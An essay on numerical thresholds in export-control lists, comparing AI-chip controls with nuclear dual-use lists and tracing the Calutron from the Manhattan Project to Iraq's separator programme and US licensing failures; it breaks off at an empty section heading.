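# Technical thresholds in export controls, from Calutrons and mass spectrometers to AI chips

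## How export-control lists use technical limits

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. States use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from governments and groups they distrust. Most trade needs no licence. A firm can ship furniture to almost any country without one, but it has to apply to ship a reactor part, and officials can refuse or attach conditions.

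Dual-use items, which have ordinary civil uses but can also serve a weapons or military programme, are harder to deal with than reactor parts. A precise machine tool may cut turbine blades for one customer and weapon parts for the next. Banning such exports would hurt many harmless buyers, but ignoring them could help equip a weapons programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose member states agree common lists for nuclear and nuclear-related dual-use exports, acknowledges both concerns in the opening paragraph of its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). The guidelines aim to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and prevent nuclear terrorism without hindering cooperation that contributes to neither.

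Export controls work through control lists, which are official lists of items whose export needs a licence. An exporter looks for an entry that describes the product and applies for a licence if the entry calls for one. Each list has legal force only through national or European law, but much of the content comes from international agreements. The European Union's *List of Dual-Use Items* implements five of them, including the NSG's and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. The EU list has ten categories, ranging from nuclear materials through electronics and computers to aerospace. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* has a code letter under each entry that comes from such an agreement, so an exporter can trace a rule back to the body that negotiated it.

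### The two nuclear lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has 48 member states, which coordinate their controls voluntarily, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The group keeps two lists. The NSG's *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?* explains that Part 1 covers items "especially designed or prepared for nuclear use", such as reactors, enrichment plants and nuclear material itself. Part 1 is commonly called the Trigger List because transferring an item on it triggers safeguards, which are accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Part 2 covers dual-use items, which industry buys for other reasons but which could also make a major contribution to a bomb or to an uninspected nuclear programme.

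The group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) set strict conditions for exports under Part 1. The recipient's government must formally rule out any use in a nuclear explosive, and a state without nuclear weapons must normally have accepted IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Enrichment plants face further conditions, including that the supplier should seek a legally binding promise that no such plant will produce uranium enriched above 20%. This limit is also numerical, but it applies to what the buyer does with the plant after delivery. The UK government's *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'* advises most exporters to allow four months for a foreign government's assurance, and a small share of cases take more than a year.

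Part 2 exists because Part 1 failed to control dual-use goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* describes how a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Iraq) pursued a secret weapons programme largely by buying such goods and using them to build Trigger List items. Suppliers wrote the second list in 1991 and 1992, and it held some 65 items when it took effect in January 1993, by VERTIC's count. Its conditions are lighter than Part 1's. Before approving a sale, the supplier should get a statement from the end-user of the item's purpose and location, and an assurance that nobody will use it for a nuclear explosive or in nuclear work outside IAEA safeguards. The sale of a dual-use item does not by itself bring in inspectors, so much more depends on the decision to export and on how well the list describes the things worth stopping.

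### Three ways to define an item

A list can define an item by its purpose, using phrases such as "especially designed or prepared" or "specially designed", the usual phrase in US law. Purpose can even decide the status of a plain material. The UK government notes that nuclear-grade graphite is on the Trigger List only if it is for use in a reactor. Defining items by purpose directly addresses the uses that officials worry about, but it is hard to check, because two identical objects can have different legal status. It can also cover trivial parts. In the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online text of the main US dual-use list, a note exempts scope mounts, sling swivels and recoil pads for firearms because they no longer warrant being treated as specially designed parts.

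The simplest way to define a controlled item is by type of instrument. The same US list controls "telescopic sights" with no further qualification. Under a general note in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines, an entry with no specifications covers every variety of the item. Anyone can apply such a rule, but it controls the cheapest model as strictly as the best one.

A parameter threshold is a numerical limit on a measurable property of an item, above which an export licence is needed. Sometimes the stricter controls apply below the limit, as in US law on shotguns with barrels under 18 inches. Thresholds can also sort items into tiers. For certain rifles and pistols, detachable magazines holding 17 to 50 rounds have their own paragraph on the Commerce list, while smaller ones fall under a general paragraph for parts and larger ones under the separate US munitions list. The entries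 for electromagnetic isotope separators and mass spectrometers also use thresholds, based on beam current and mass resolution respectively. The entry for AI chips uses processing speed, with a main limit of 4,800 on a scale that *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) sets out.

Entries often combine these methods. One entry on the US list covers laser aiming devices and illuminators (a type) that are specially designed for firearms (a purpose) and operate at a wavelength above 400 and up to 710 nanometres (a threshold).

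### What a number buys, and what it costs

Technical thresholds are attractive because people can apply them without knowing anything about the buyer. An exporter can read the figure off the data sheet, a customs officer can compare the shipping papers with the list, and a laboratory can settle a dispute. Governments that would never agree on whose intentions are peaceful can also still negotiate a figure and change it later.

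Even so, a numerical limit needs a measurement rule, because without one two honest laboratories could test the same machine and disagree about whether it is controlled. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls some machine tools by how accurately they position the workpiece, and its guidelines specify how to test this. The machine and the measuring equipment must stay at the same ambient temperature for 12 hours before the test and throughout it. The measuring equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the machine is expected to be, and the supply voltage may vary by no more than 10%.

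The larger drawback is that the number is a proxy. Governments regulate a property such as positioning accuracy because they can measure it and think it indicates what a weapons programme could make with the item. The match is imperfect, so a limit can catch items that do not matter, such as a fast computer for a weather office (over-inclusion), and miss items that do (under-inclusion). Moving the limit mostly trades one error for the other, since a stricter figure stops more dangerous sales and more harmless ones. To reduce both errors at once, a government needs a better proxy or more information about the buyer.

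Fixed technical limits work less well over time. As civil products improve, more of them cross the limit, and the list covers more ordinary goods. Engineers may also learn to get the same dangerous result from equipment that falls short of the limit. Fixing the first problem requires a looser limit and fixing the second requires a stricter one, so a regulator facing both cannot solve them by changing one number.

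Shipping an item in pieces is an older problem. The NSG's general notes state that the transfer of component parts should not defeat the controls, but add that governments will "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts". The 2023 edition still included that sentence.

### Catch-all controls and licensing policy

No list can name everything a weapons programme might buy, so governments add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows or is told of a prohibited end use. Under paragraph 5 of the NSG's dual-use guidelines, suppliers should make sure that their national law requires authorisation for unlisted items that "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part," for a nuclear explosive activity. The guidelines define that activity broadly, from research and design to testing and maintenance, and encourage suppliers to tell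 one another when they refuse a sale on this ground. Paragraph 5 is narrower than the group's basic principle for listed items, which also covers uninspected fuel-cycle work and nuclear terrorism.

A catch-all control can cover goods that fall below a technical threshold, because it applies to their end use rather than their performance. It depends on someone knowing that use, so an exporter who has no reason for suspicion and hears nothing from the government will ship the goods. Thresholds handle routine cases, and catch-alls handle those where intelligence or an unusual order exposes the buyer.

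A listed item may still be sold, depending on the licensing policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them, while case-by-case review has no such default. The NSG's dual-use guidelines list factors for officials to weigh, including whether the stated use suits both the item and the buyer, and whether the buyer has a history of clandestine procurement. A government can therefore greatly change a control's effect without moving the threshold, by changing how it treats applications.

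In the United States, different agencies administer the two nuclear lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces dual-use export rules, maintains the Commerce Control List, which includes the NSG's dual-use items. Anything subject to BIS regulations but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence, though catch-all controls and embargoes still apply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses equipment and material made for nuclear use. Until October 2013, the Commerce list also had fourteen entries for such items, but only as cross-references to the commission's rules, according to the eCFR. BIS controls AI chips, under entries 3A090 and 4A090. Legally, they are dual-use goods with a performance limit, like machine tools or spectrometers.

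### Are AI chips like nuclear equipment?

Several authors want chips to be treated more like nuclear items. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to handle advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", and cite the NSG as a precedent. They argue that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that went into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. Chips are also physical, so officials can count and track them, unlike algorithms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives similar reasons: advanced training takes many chips, large numbers of them are detectable, and few firms make them.

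That correlation supports chip thresholds less than it seems to, because it concerns the total computing power that goes into a model. A chip threshold limits the speed of one chip, but the total also depends on how many chips a developer has and how long they run.

The most detailed comparison with the NSG is in Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would withhold large quantities of top chips from states that did not meet agreed safety standards, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to safeguards. He thinks the supply of chips would be easier to control, because many steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company, while each dual-use good on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

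In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, likened a US decision to let Nvidia make AI chips for China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic* (2026).

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and has a commercial stake, rejects all of this. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang called the uranium analogy "lousy" and said that China can make chips itself. He argued that the same logic would cover ordinary processors, memory and even electricity. Patel answered that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory, and that any extra computing power helps a developer train a better model. When Patel put Huawei's 910C chip at a half to a third of an Nvidia H200, Huang replied that Chinese firms use twice as many. A per-chip limit mostly raises costs if using more chips is cheap,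 but it is a real constraint if power, networking or factory capacity makes that expensive. Huang told a Stanford class much the same about the bomb comparison, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*.

Some critics with no commercial interest in chips point to the size of the civil market. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that both technologies need finite physical inputs, but argue that nuclear work has a hard line between peaceful and military use and AI has none. A system that helps chemists find drugs could help someone else make a neurotoxin. Private firms also dominate AI development. By the paper's figures, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Klyman and Piliero draw the nuclear line too sharply, since France reprocesses spent fuel for civil reactors.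 More importantly, the line is clearest for Part 1 items, and suppliers wrote Part 2 because ordinary industrial equipment has no such line either.

Factories make AI chips in the millions, which is a real difference from isotope separators, which have no comparable market. Belfield replies that the controls need only cover the very best chips, which make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Such controls would not cover laptops and phones, but they would still affect civil customers who want the very best chips, and those are the main customers for AI chips.

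Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a different objection in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A limit can be set just below the point where a capability arrives all at once, but any limit on a capability that grows smoothly is somewhat arbitrary and can only delay other countries. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give the controlling country a window of time before others catch up.

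Belfield argues that yearly improvement in chips helps export controls, because a stockpile goes out of date quickly and a state cut off from new chips falls behind. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) treats the pace of change as a problem, arguing that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. These positions are compatible if the goals differ. Fast obsolescence helps a government that wants to keep a rival behind the frontier. But if the goal is to deny a rival one particular ability, such as finding flaws in other countries' software, controls become less effective as better algorithms bring that ability within reach of older or fewer chips.

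The chip rules also depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice diversion through third countries, and stop a barred buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no means of doing any of this. Neither does an ordinary performance limit on a machine tool. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that technical thresholds are "always imperfect, but still feasible" and that governments should keep monitoring and renegotiating them.

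AI chips are more like the machines on the dual-use list than like uranium or bombs, which most of the debate compares them with. Factories build these machines, civilian customers buy them, and governments define them by a numerical limit. Some of those limits are more than thirty years old, so we can examine whether the property officials chose to measure tracked the capability they wanted to control, and for how long.

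## The Calutron, from laboratory instrument to uranium plant and back

In April 1940 Alfred Nier, a physicist at the University of Minnesota, used a mass spectrometer to collect a tiny sample of uranium-235. A mass spectrometer identifies substances by measuring the masses of their ions (electrically charged atoms or molecules). Uranium-235 is the lighter of uranium's two main isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) and makes up only about 0.7% of the natural metal. Niels Bohr had predicted that slow neutrons would split this isotope and not the common one. Physicists at Columbia University tested Nier's sample and confirmed Bohr's prediction.

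A bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235. Separating it chemically from uranium's other isotopes was difficult, because the isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. But isotopes differ slightly in mass, and Nier's instrument sorted ions by mass.

The Calutron separated uranium isotopes with a magnet. In a magnetic field, lighter uranium atoms move in a tighter circle than heavier ones, as the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Oak Ridge* explains, so two isotopes that start together arrive in slightly different places. A detector placed there can measure how much of each isotope a sample contains, and containers placed there can collect the isotopes separately. A machine that collects them is called an electromagnetic isotope separator, and the Calutron was the first built at industrial scale.

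### From micrograms to a factory

Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to make uranium-235 this way in quantity. British and American committees had already passed over the idea because spectrometers yielded so little. Positive ions repel one another, so physicists expected a strong beam to spread until the isotopes overlapped. William Parkins, who worked on the project as a young physicist, calculated in *The Uranium Bomb, the Calutron, and the Space-Charge Problem* (2005) that a thousand separators operating within the theoretical limit would have taken more than five years to collect one kilogram.

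In practice the beams held together much better than that. Parkins and two colleagues at Cornell University noticed this in the summer of 1941, while separating lithium-6 for a study of a new cancer therapy. Lawrence had guessed the same from his work on the cyclotron, a particle accelerator he had invented, and he converted one to test the idea. According to a history by Berkeley Lab, as his laboratory is now called, the converted machine used "the principle of the mass spectrograph", an early form of the spectrometer. In January 1942 a nine-hour run produced 18 micrograms of enriched uranium, about ten times what Nier had collected.

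According to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*, Lawrence told the government's uranium committee in May 1942 that he foresaw no fundamental difficulties in building a large plant. In September the committee settled on a plant that would make 100 grams a day. Construction began in February 1943 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, under the code name Y-12. Planners expected the method to need more labour, electricity and scarce material than its rivals, but it already worked, and the Army could build the plant in blocks and start each block without waiting for the others.

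Compared with that nine-hour run, 100 grams a day was an increase of several million times. Very roughly, a factor of a thousand came from building more machines, and the remaining few thousand from getting more out of each one. Nier's laboratory and Y-12 used the same physics, but differed in how much material each machine processed and how many machines they had. This matters for writing rules because an official can measure a single machine's throughput, or a close proxy such as beam current, but can't tell from testing it how many machines the buyer already has or can build itself.

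At full capacity Y-12 had 1,152 separators, by Parkins's count. Engineers arranged them in large groups called racetracks, after the oval shape of the first ones. The Department of Energy lists nine racetracks for the first stage of enrichment (Alpha) and eight for the second (Beta), in a complex with nearly 80 acres of floor space. Construction employment peaked at almost 12,000 in July 1944, and operating employment at almost 22,000 in August 1945. The total cost was almost $573 million.

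Much of that equipment was electromagnets, and copper for the coils was scarce in wartime, so the Army borrowed silver from the Treasury. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Our Hidden Past* puts the loan at 14,700 tons, worth $600 million, slightly more than the cost of everything else at the plant. Cameron Reed, a physicist who traced the metal through government microfilms, writes in *Bullion to B-fields* that contractors melted the bars and cast them into magnet parts between October 1942 and September 1944. He told Inside Science that the silver would have made a cube 35 feet on each side. The Treasury eventually got the silver back.

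Rust and sediment shorted out the magnet coils of the plant's first racetrack, and repairs took four months. Insulators failed on later racetracks. Most of the operators were young women from rural Tennessee who had no scientific training and did not know what the machines were for. Parkins recalled that they became much better than the Berkeley staff at running the machines.

The uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb came from the Beta racetracks at Y-12. Two other Oak Ridge plants had supplied Y-12 with uranium partly enriched by different methods. One of those methods, gaseous diffusion, soon proved faster and cheaper. By the end of 1946, according to the Department of Energy, workers had dismantled all nine Alpha racetracks and six of the eight Beta ones. The United States used Calutrons to make bomb material for about three years.

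### Secrecy in place of a licence

No parameter threshold applied to the Calutrons. The government owned them and did not intend to sell any, so it did not need a rule about which models a firm could ship and instead tried to control what people knew.

That effort began before the government was involved. *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter in a reference work on US secrecy rules, dates it to early 1939, when a few American physicists saw that a bomb might be possible and withheld their own results on fission. The chapter calls this unprecedented for university scientists. Their first attempt to get others to join failed, but a second had succeeded by mid-1940, while the military still said it had no interest. Civilian agencies then imposed formal controls, and the Army added stricter ones when it took over in June 1942. A year later President Roosevelt wrote to Robert Oppenheimer,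 who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, that the work had to be "even more drastically guarded than other highly secret war developments".

According to Parkins, messages between Berkeley and Oak Ridge used so many code words that they read as gibberish, and staff could not say "uranium". Workers at Y-12 saw almost nothing arrive or leave, and for a time their managers told them that the plant broadcast radio signals to jam enemy communications. On the train to California in February 1942, the Cornell group mailed its paper on ion beams to *Physical Review* and asked the journal to hold it until the war ended. The journal published it in December 1947.

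The paper reported that strong ion beams hold together, which may have been the most valuable secret. By Parkins's account, both Germany and Japan considered separating uranium electromagnetically but gave up because they thought the repulsion between ions could not be overcome. A licence requirement for magnets or vacuum pumps would not have revealed the secret to them, nor would it have hindered them, since they were not trying to build the machine.

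This kind of secrecy lasts only until someone demonstrates the secret fact. *Declassifying Classified Information* counts the explosion over Hiroshima as the first major declassification, since it showed every other government that a fission weapon worked. The Soviet Union soon had its own electromagnetic plant, the Elektrokhimpribor Combine. According to NTI's *Elektrokhimpribor Combine*, the Soviet government established it in 1947 in the closed town of Sverdlovsk-45, and it first made highly enriched uranium for weapons. Soviet engineers used the electromagnetic method to finish enriching uranium that a diffusion plant had partly enriched, much as Y-12 had done, and a 1951 bomb test used the result.

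### What the government released, and when

Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth that introduced the word "calutron" to the public. Officials had used written tests to decide what the report could include, and one of them reads like an early attempt at a threshold. A fact could pass if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The test limited how much effort a rival could save by reading the report, which is close to what governments care about but impossible to measure.

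A committee under the physical chemist Richard Tolman then wrote the first general guide to declassification, which President Truman approved in 1946. Its members thought that concealing science might make sense for national security if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would weaken the country over twenty years.

The Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999) lists what came out in each year. For the electromagnetic process the order was:

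| Year | What officials declassified |
|---|---|
| 1946 | General physics of ion beams and electrical discharges, without reference to secret plants |
| 1952 | Single Calutron units, without identifying them as parts of the production plant |
| 1953 | Large magnet arrays |
| 1956 | Whole electromagnetic plants, including their capacity and high-intensity ion sources |

Officials declassified the basic science first, then information about individual Calutrons, and finally information about the plant. They kept the number of machines and their throughput secret longest, and these were what distinguished Y-12 from a physics laboratory. The declassification dates show when publication was permitted, which the public did not necessarily notice. The Department of Energy says that usually only classification officers heard about each decision, and word spread as scientists learned what they could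 now write about.

Mass spectrometry was handled separately. The 1946 guidance released spectrographic methods of analysing isotopes, along with special instruments for the purpose. A revised guide in 1948, which followed a conference with Britain and Canada, added a numerical limit. Authors could describe methods and instruments as long as the procedure was no more accurate than 0.1% of the isotopic abundance for heavy elements. An accompanying note warned against revealing classified purity specifications, so officials probably worried that a very precise method would show how pure the weapons programme needed its materials to be.

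This was a performance limit on mass spectrometry, set decades before export-control lists had one, though it applied to publications rather than shipments. The 1946 guidance also set a limit for reactors, allowing some information on small experimental ones that ran at under 100 kilowatts. Officials sorting thousands of documents found fixed figures useful for the same reason customs officers do.

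Two things made the 1956 release of whole plants easier. First, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to release only what would not adversely affect the country's defence and security, but the 1954 act allowed it to release anything that posed no "undue risk". Second, the United States had stopped enriching uranium this way a decade earlier. It protected details of methods that it still relied on or expected to use. The 1948 guide kept the detailed mechanical design of uranium centrifuges secret, and as late as 1992 officials were withholding the design of a seal in the gaseous diffusion plants.

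The commission seems to have treated a method that was obsolete for the United States as safe to publish. But a country without a diffusion plant has less reason to mind that the Calutron is slow and expensive. *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, a 1991 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, observed that Iraq had chosen the enrichment method described most completely in the scientific literature.

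The commission later wrote a rule that matched the danger more closely. From 1967, research on most new ways of separating isotopes stayed open until a method had "a reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities" of material for weapons or reactors, after which the research became secret. The rule tested capability without setting a numerical threshold, so someone had to judge each case. Research on the Calutron would obviously have been secret under this test. But according to a 1972 entry in the Department of Energy's list, the policy did not apply to methods the commission had already released, such as electromagnetic separation.

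### Isotopes for hospitals and laboratories

Two Beta racetracks survived the dismantling of 1946. The next year Eugene Wigner, who directed what became Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked for permission to use Calutrons to make isotopes for physics experiments. The Department of Energy's history describes the surviving racetracks' output as radioisotopes, but the laboratory and other accounts describe it as stable isotopes, which do not decay. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Stable Isotope Production and Research Center* reports that the Y-12 Calutrons made more than 230 stable isotopes between 1945 and 1998.

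The design used for uranium could also separate the isotopes of almost any other element, so one installation could serve many small customers. Parkins writes that it produced hundreds of kilograms of isotopes for physics, chemistry, earth science, biology and medicine, which were sold at cost to thousands of buyers. He considers this a more important legacy than the bomb. Sixty-seven tons of the wartime silver stayed in one building at Y-12 until 1970 and, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, helped to separate isotopes for medical research.

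The civil work always overlapped with weapons work. Lithium-6, which the Cornell group had wanted for cancer patients, turned out to be useful in hydrogen bombs, and the Oak Ridge Calutrons supplied it for thermonuclear weapons research. The Soviet electromagnetic plant made lithium-6 for the country's first thermonuclear test and later switched to isotopes for science and industry. An inspector who knew which isotope a machine was making would not always have known what it was for.

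Y-12 stopped making isotopes in 1998. American users then relied on the remaining stock or bought from abroad, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL facilities will supercharge US isotope production* explains. Russia is a major supplier. Elektrokhimpribor, the former weapons-uranium plant, now belongs to the state nuclear company Rosatom and supplies gadolinium-160, the starting material for a promising medical isotope, according to Atom Media's *Rosatom scientists developed technology for production of promising medical isotope terbium-161*. Atom Media says the Russian nuclear industry makes a wider range of medical isotopes than any other.

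The United States has begun to produce its own stable isotopes again. The Department of Energy's *DOE Expands Stable Isotope Production Capabilities at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2026) reports that a new electromagnetic separator there routinely enriches ytterbium-176, which manufacturers use to make a radioactive cancer drug. In the same run, the separator can collect ytterbium-171, which is used in atomic clocks and quantum computers. A larger centre at Oak Ridge should start opening in phases in 2028. One half will hold centrifuges, which are better for bulk production, and the other an electromagnetic separator, which makes smaller quantities but can handle more elements. Civil demand for electromagnetic separators is therefore likely to last, but it is tiny next to the demand for spectrometers or computer chips, so a strict export limit on separators would inconvenience few buyers.

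Private firms have also entered the field. In August 2026 Actinide, a Dallas company that builds its own Calutrons, announced that it had enriched uranium for reactor fuel. Olszewski (2026), in *Actinide becomes first startup to ever enrich uranium, producing HALEU*, says that the machine had been making ytterbium-176 for a commercial customer just weeks before. HALEU, or high-assay low-enriched uranium, is a fuel for advanced reactors with less than 20% uranium-235, the same limit the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets for exported enrichment plants. The switch from a medical product to a nuclear one took less time than many export licences do, and a limit on the machine's performance would have applied equally to both uses. The company's chief executive, Eric Olszewski, also presented a second-generation machine, which the company estimates will have about half the throughput of the entire federal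 Calutron fleet.

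## Iraq's separators and the list written after 1991

Iraq started work on electromagnetic separators in 1982, a year after Israeli aircraft bombed its Osirak reactor and more than three decades after the United States had dismantled most of its own separators. Jay Davis, an accelerator specialist, and David Kay, who led three of the inspection teams in Iraq, described the programme in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, published in July 1992 while inspections were still going on. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who appears to have run the programme, told the inspectors that the government had switched from reactors to enriching uranium because investment in enrichment would leave Iraq with dual-use industry and trained people. Jaffar had good reason to stress the civil benefits, but his remark also helps to explain why outsiders found the programme hard to detect.

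Iraq explored five enrichment methods at once, including centrifuges and lasers. It concentrated on electromagnetic separation, partly because its large hydroelectric plants, which were idle much of the time, could supply the large amount of electricity the method needs.

### What the inspectors found

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction and the means of making them. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections with help from a new UN commission. The first IAEA team arrived in May 1991 and visited a bombed complex at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, which analysts had taken for a centrifuge or missile plant. The team ruled out both, but one large hall had a power supply and layout that suggested electromagnetic separation. During the visit, an Iraqi engineer defected and described a huge separator project.

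The proof came in June. Observers had seen Iraqis repeatedly bury, dig up and move large circular pieces of equipment. On 23 June guards kept inspectors out of a military site where such equipment was stored, and when they let the team in three days later, it was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived without warning at another compound, near Fallujah. The guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back gate. Other members of the team drove around the compound and photographed the whole convoy. Iraqi security men fired on the photographers, then stopped and searched them, but did not get the film. Davis and Kay believe this was the first successful no-notice inspection anywhere. Under pressure from the UN, Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes and gave the inspectors seminars on the separators.

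Iraq still denied that it wanted a bomb. In September Kay took a team of 45 to Baghdad to look for the paperwork, which Iraqi staff had been moving from place to place since the inspections began. On 23 September the team found reports on bomb design in one building. The next day it found the programme's procurement and personnel records in another, across the street from hotels that inspectors had been using for months. Iraqi forces held the team in the car park for four days. About 70,000 pages eventually reached Vienna.

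Davis and Kay estimate that the equipment and staff Iraq committed between 1981 and 1991 may have been worth $5 billion to $10 billion. The programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. That is close to the number who operated Y-12 at its peak, but Iraq's total also includes people working on bomb design and other enrichment methods. Tarmiya alone was to cost $2 billion to $3 billion, and Iraq was building a copy of it in the north.

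Davis and Kay estimate in their article that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The evidence for so short a time is mixed. Tarmiya's main hall had room for 70 separators, which at full performance could have supplied one or two bombs a year. When the war began, eight were running, none of them reliably at full performance, and 17 more were being assembled. Iraq had been installing about one a month, and at that pace it would have needed roughly five more years to fill the hall, so the estimate seems to depend on faster work. The plant's declared output was about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%, and Iraq had made less than a gram of anything above 10%. Davis and Kay say they do not know whether Iraq could have got all 70 machines working as designed, but they were impressed by the quality of the engineering and of the engineers, who had already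 solved the relevant problems on prototypes.

### Why the controls missed it

Almost nobody was looking for electromagnetic separation. Davis and Kay call that a major intelligence error, and blame the IAEA and independent experts as well as national agencies. Even after the inspectors began to understand the separators' role, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq relied so heavily on them. But Iraq had no better method ready and was willing to pay for this one.

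Analysts also judged the method by its record in the Second World War. Iraq's engineers used modern electronics and computer-controlled manufacturing, which made their machines more reliable than the originals and kept them running more of the time. An estimate based on the 1940s plant was therefore too low. Any rule based on what a technology could do when officials last examined it can become outdated in the same way.

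Secrecy gave no protection either, since officials had lifted it in stages up to 1956. Iraq started from unclassified Manhattan Project data, which saved time. The programme still went through several generations of prototypes over most of a decade, so the published record was far from a complete set of instructions.

Export controls might have made up for the lack of secrecy, but they covered little of what Iraq needed. According to Davis and Kay, the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics were all "uncontrolled items available to any research laboratory". Iraq bought much of its industrial equipment and material abroad but designed and built the separators at home, so no supplier ever had to decide whether to sell it one. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have alerted the intelligence agencies. That is a fair question, because a laboratory and a factory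 may order the same goods and differ only in quantity, and a list that describes single items cannot reflect that difference.

International inspection had a similar gap. Iraq did its early separator work at Tuwaitha, its declared nuclear research centre, where IAEA inspectors regularly visited two reactors. Their job was to check declared nuclear material. The IAEA had the authority to request special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used it, and no government had asked it to do so in Iraq.

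Controls did work against one of the alternatives, gaseous diffusion, which had replaced the Calutron in the United States. Iraq considered it but decided against it, partly because its scientists expected the purchases to attract attention, as they later told inspectors. Suppliers' vigilance over diffusion thus helped push Iraq towards the Calutron, which suppliers had stopped worrying about.

Export controls failed in a different way with the centrifuge programme. Governments already controlled several of the materials and machines that Iraq used for it, but Iraq still bought them in abundance from Western suppliers. Davis and Kay describe this as a glaring failure of control. Adding separators to a list would not have fixed it, because the weakness was in how governments applied their existing lists.

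### What the United States licensed

The best public record of how one government applied its list is the US Commerce Department's release, on 11 March 1991, of details of the dual-use exports it had approved for Iraq since 1985. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, an analysis of that release by the Wisconsin Project, an advocacy group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, puts the exports' value at more than $1.5 billion. The department had approved 771 applications by August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

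The United States already had its own nuclear dual-use list. A 1978 law required the government to identify goods that "could be of significance for nuclear explosive purposes", and the resulting Nuclear Referral List included computers above a certain speed. The Commerce Department was supposed to consult the Energy Department about every application for a listed item, and an interagency group examined the difficult nuclear cases. That group saw 24 of the 771 applications, about 3%. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the arms control agency had no other chance to comment on whether a sale would help a nuclear or missile programme.

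The group did not always see the most important cases. It reviewed a $24,390 computer for the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission but not a $2.8 million computer that the commission bought. According to the Wisconsin Project, the CIA called the export agencies to a special meeting on Iraq in early 1989, and the Commerce Department refused to attend, saying its "judgment might be contaminated".

The group wanted Congress to take dual-use licensing away from the Commerce Department, and some of its charges go further than its evidence. It calls 20 computer sales violations because the department did not refer them to the Energy Department, reasoning that any computer that needed a licence must have been fast enough for the Nuclear Referral List. But that list was only part of the wider US control list, and every item on the wider list needed a licence. One of the 20 computers cost $2,000. The main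 counts are more solid because they come from the department's own data, but they cover only what it approved and do not establish how much Iraq received.

The technical limits in these cases worked as a threshold should, by making exporters apply for approval. The weak point was the decision that followed. Officials knew the buyer's name and the stated use when they approved each sale, and some of those uses were openly military. Two applications for machine tools and lasers mentioned work on rocket cases.

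The US licensing record looks more mixed when countries beyond Iraq are included. Officials were careful with specialised equipment but much less careful with ordinary equipment for suspicious buyers. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 1994 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), covers US licences for nuclear-related dual-use goods between fiscal years 1988 and 1992. Computers and other goods with wide civil uses made up the largest share of exports to the 36 countries GAO considered a possible concern. Officials rarely approved items that were critical for nuclear explosives and had few other uses. GAO studied eight countries closely and judged most licensing decisions for them consistent with keeping the risk low. Yet more than 1,500 licences in those eight countries had gone to organisations that were working on nuclear explosives or bomb material, or were suspected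 of it.

### A second list

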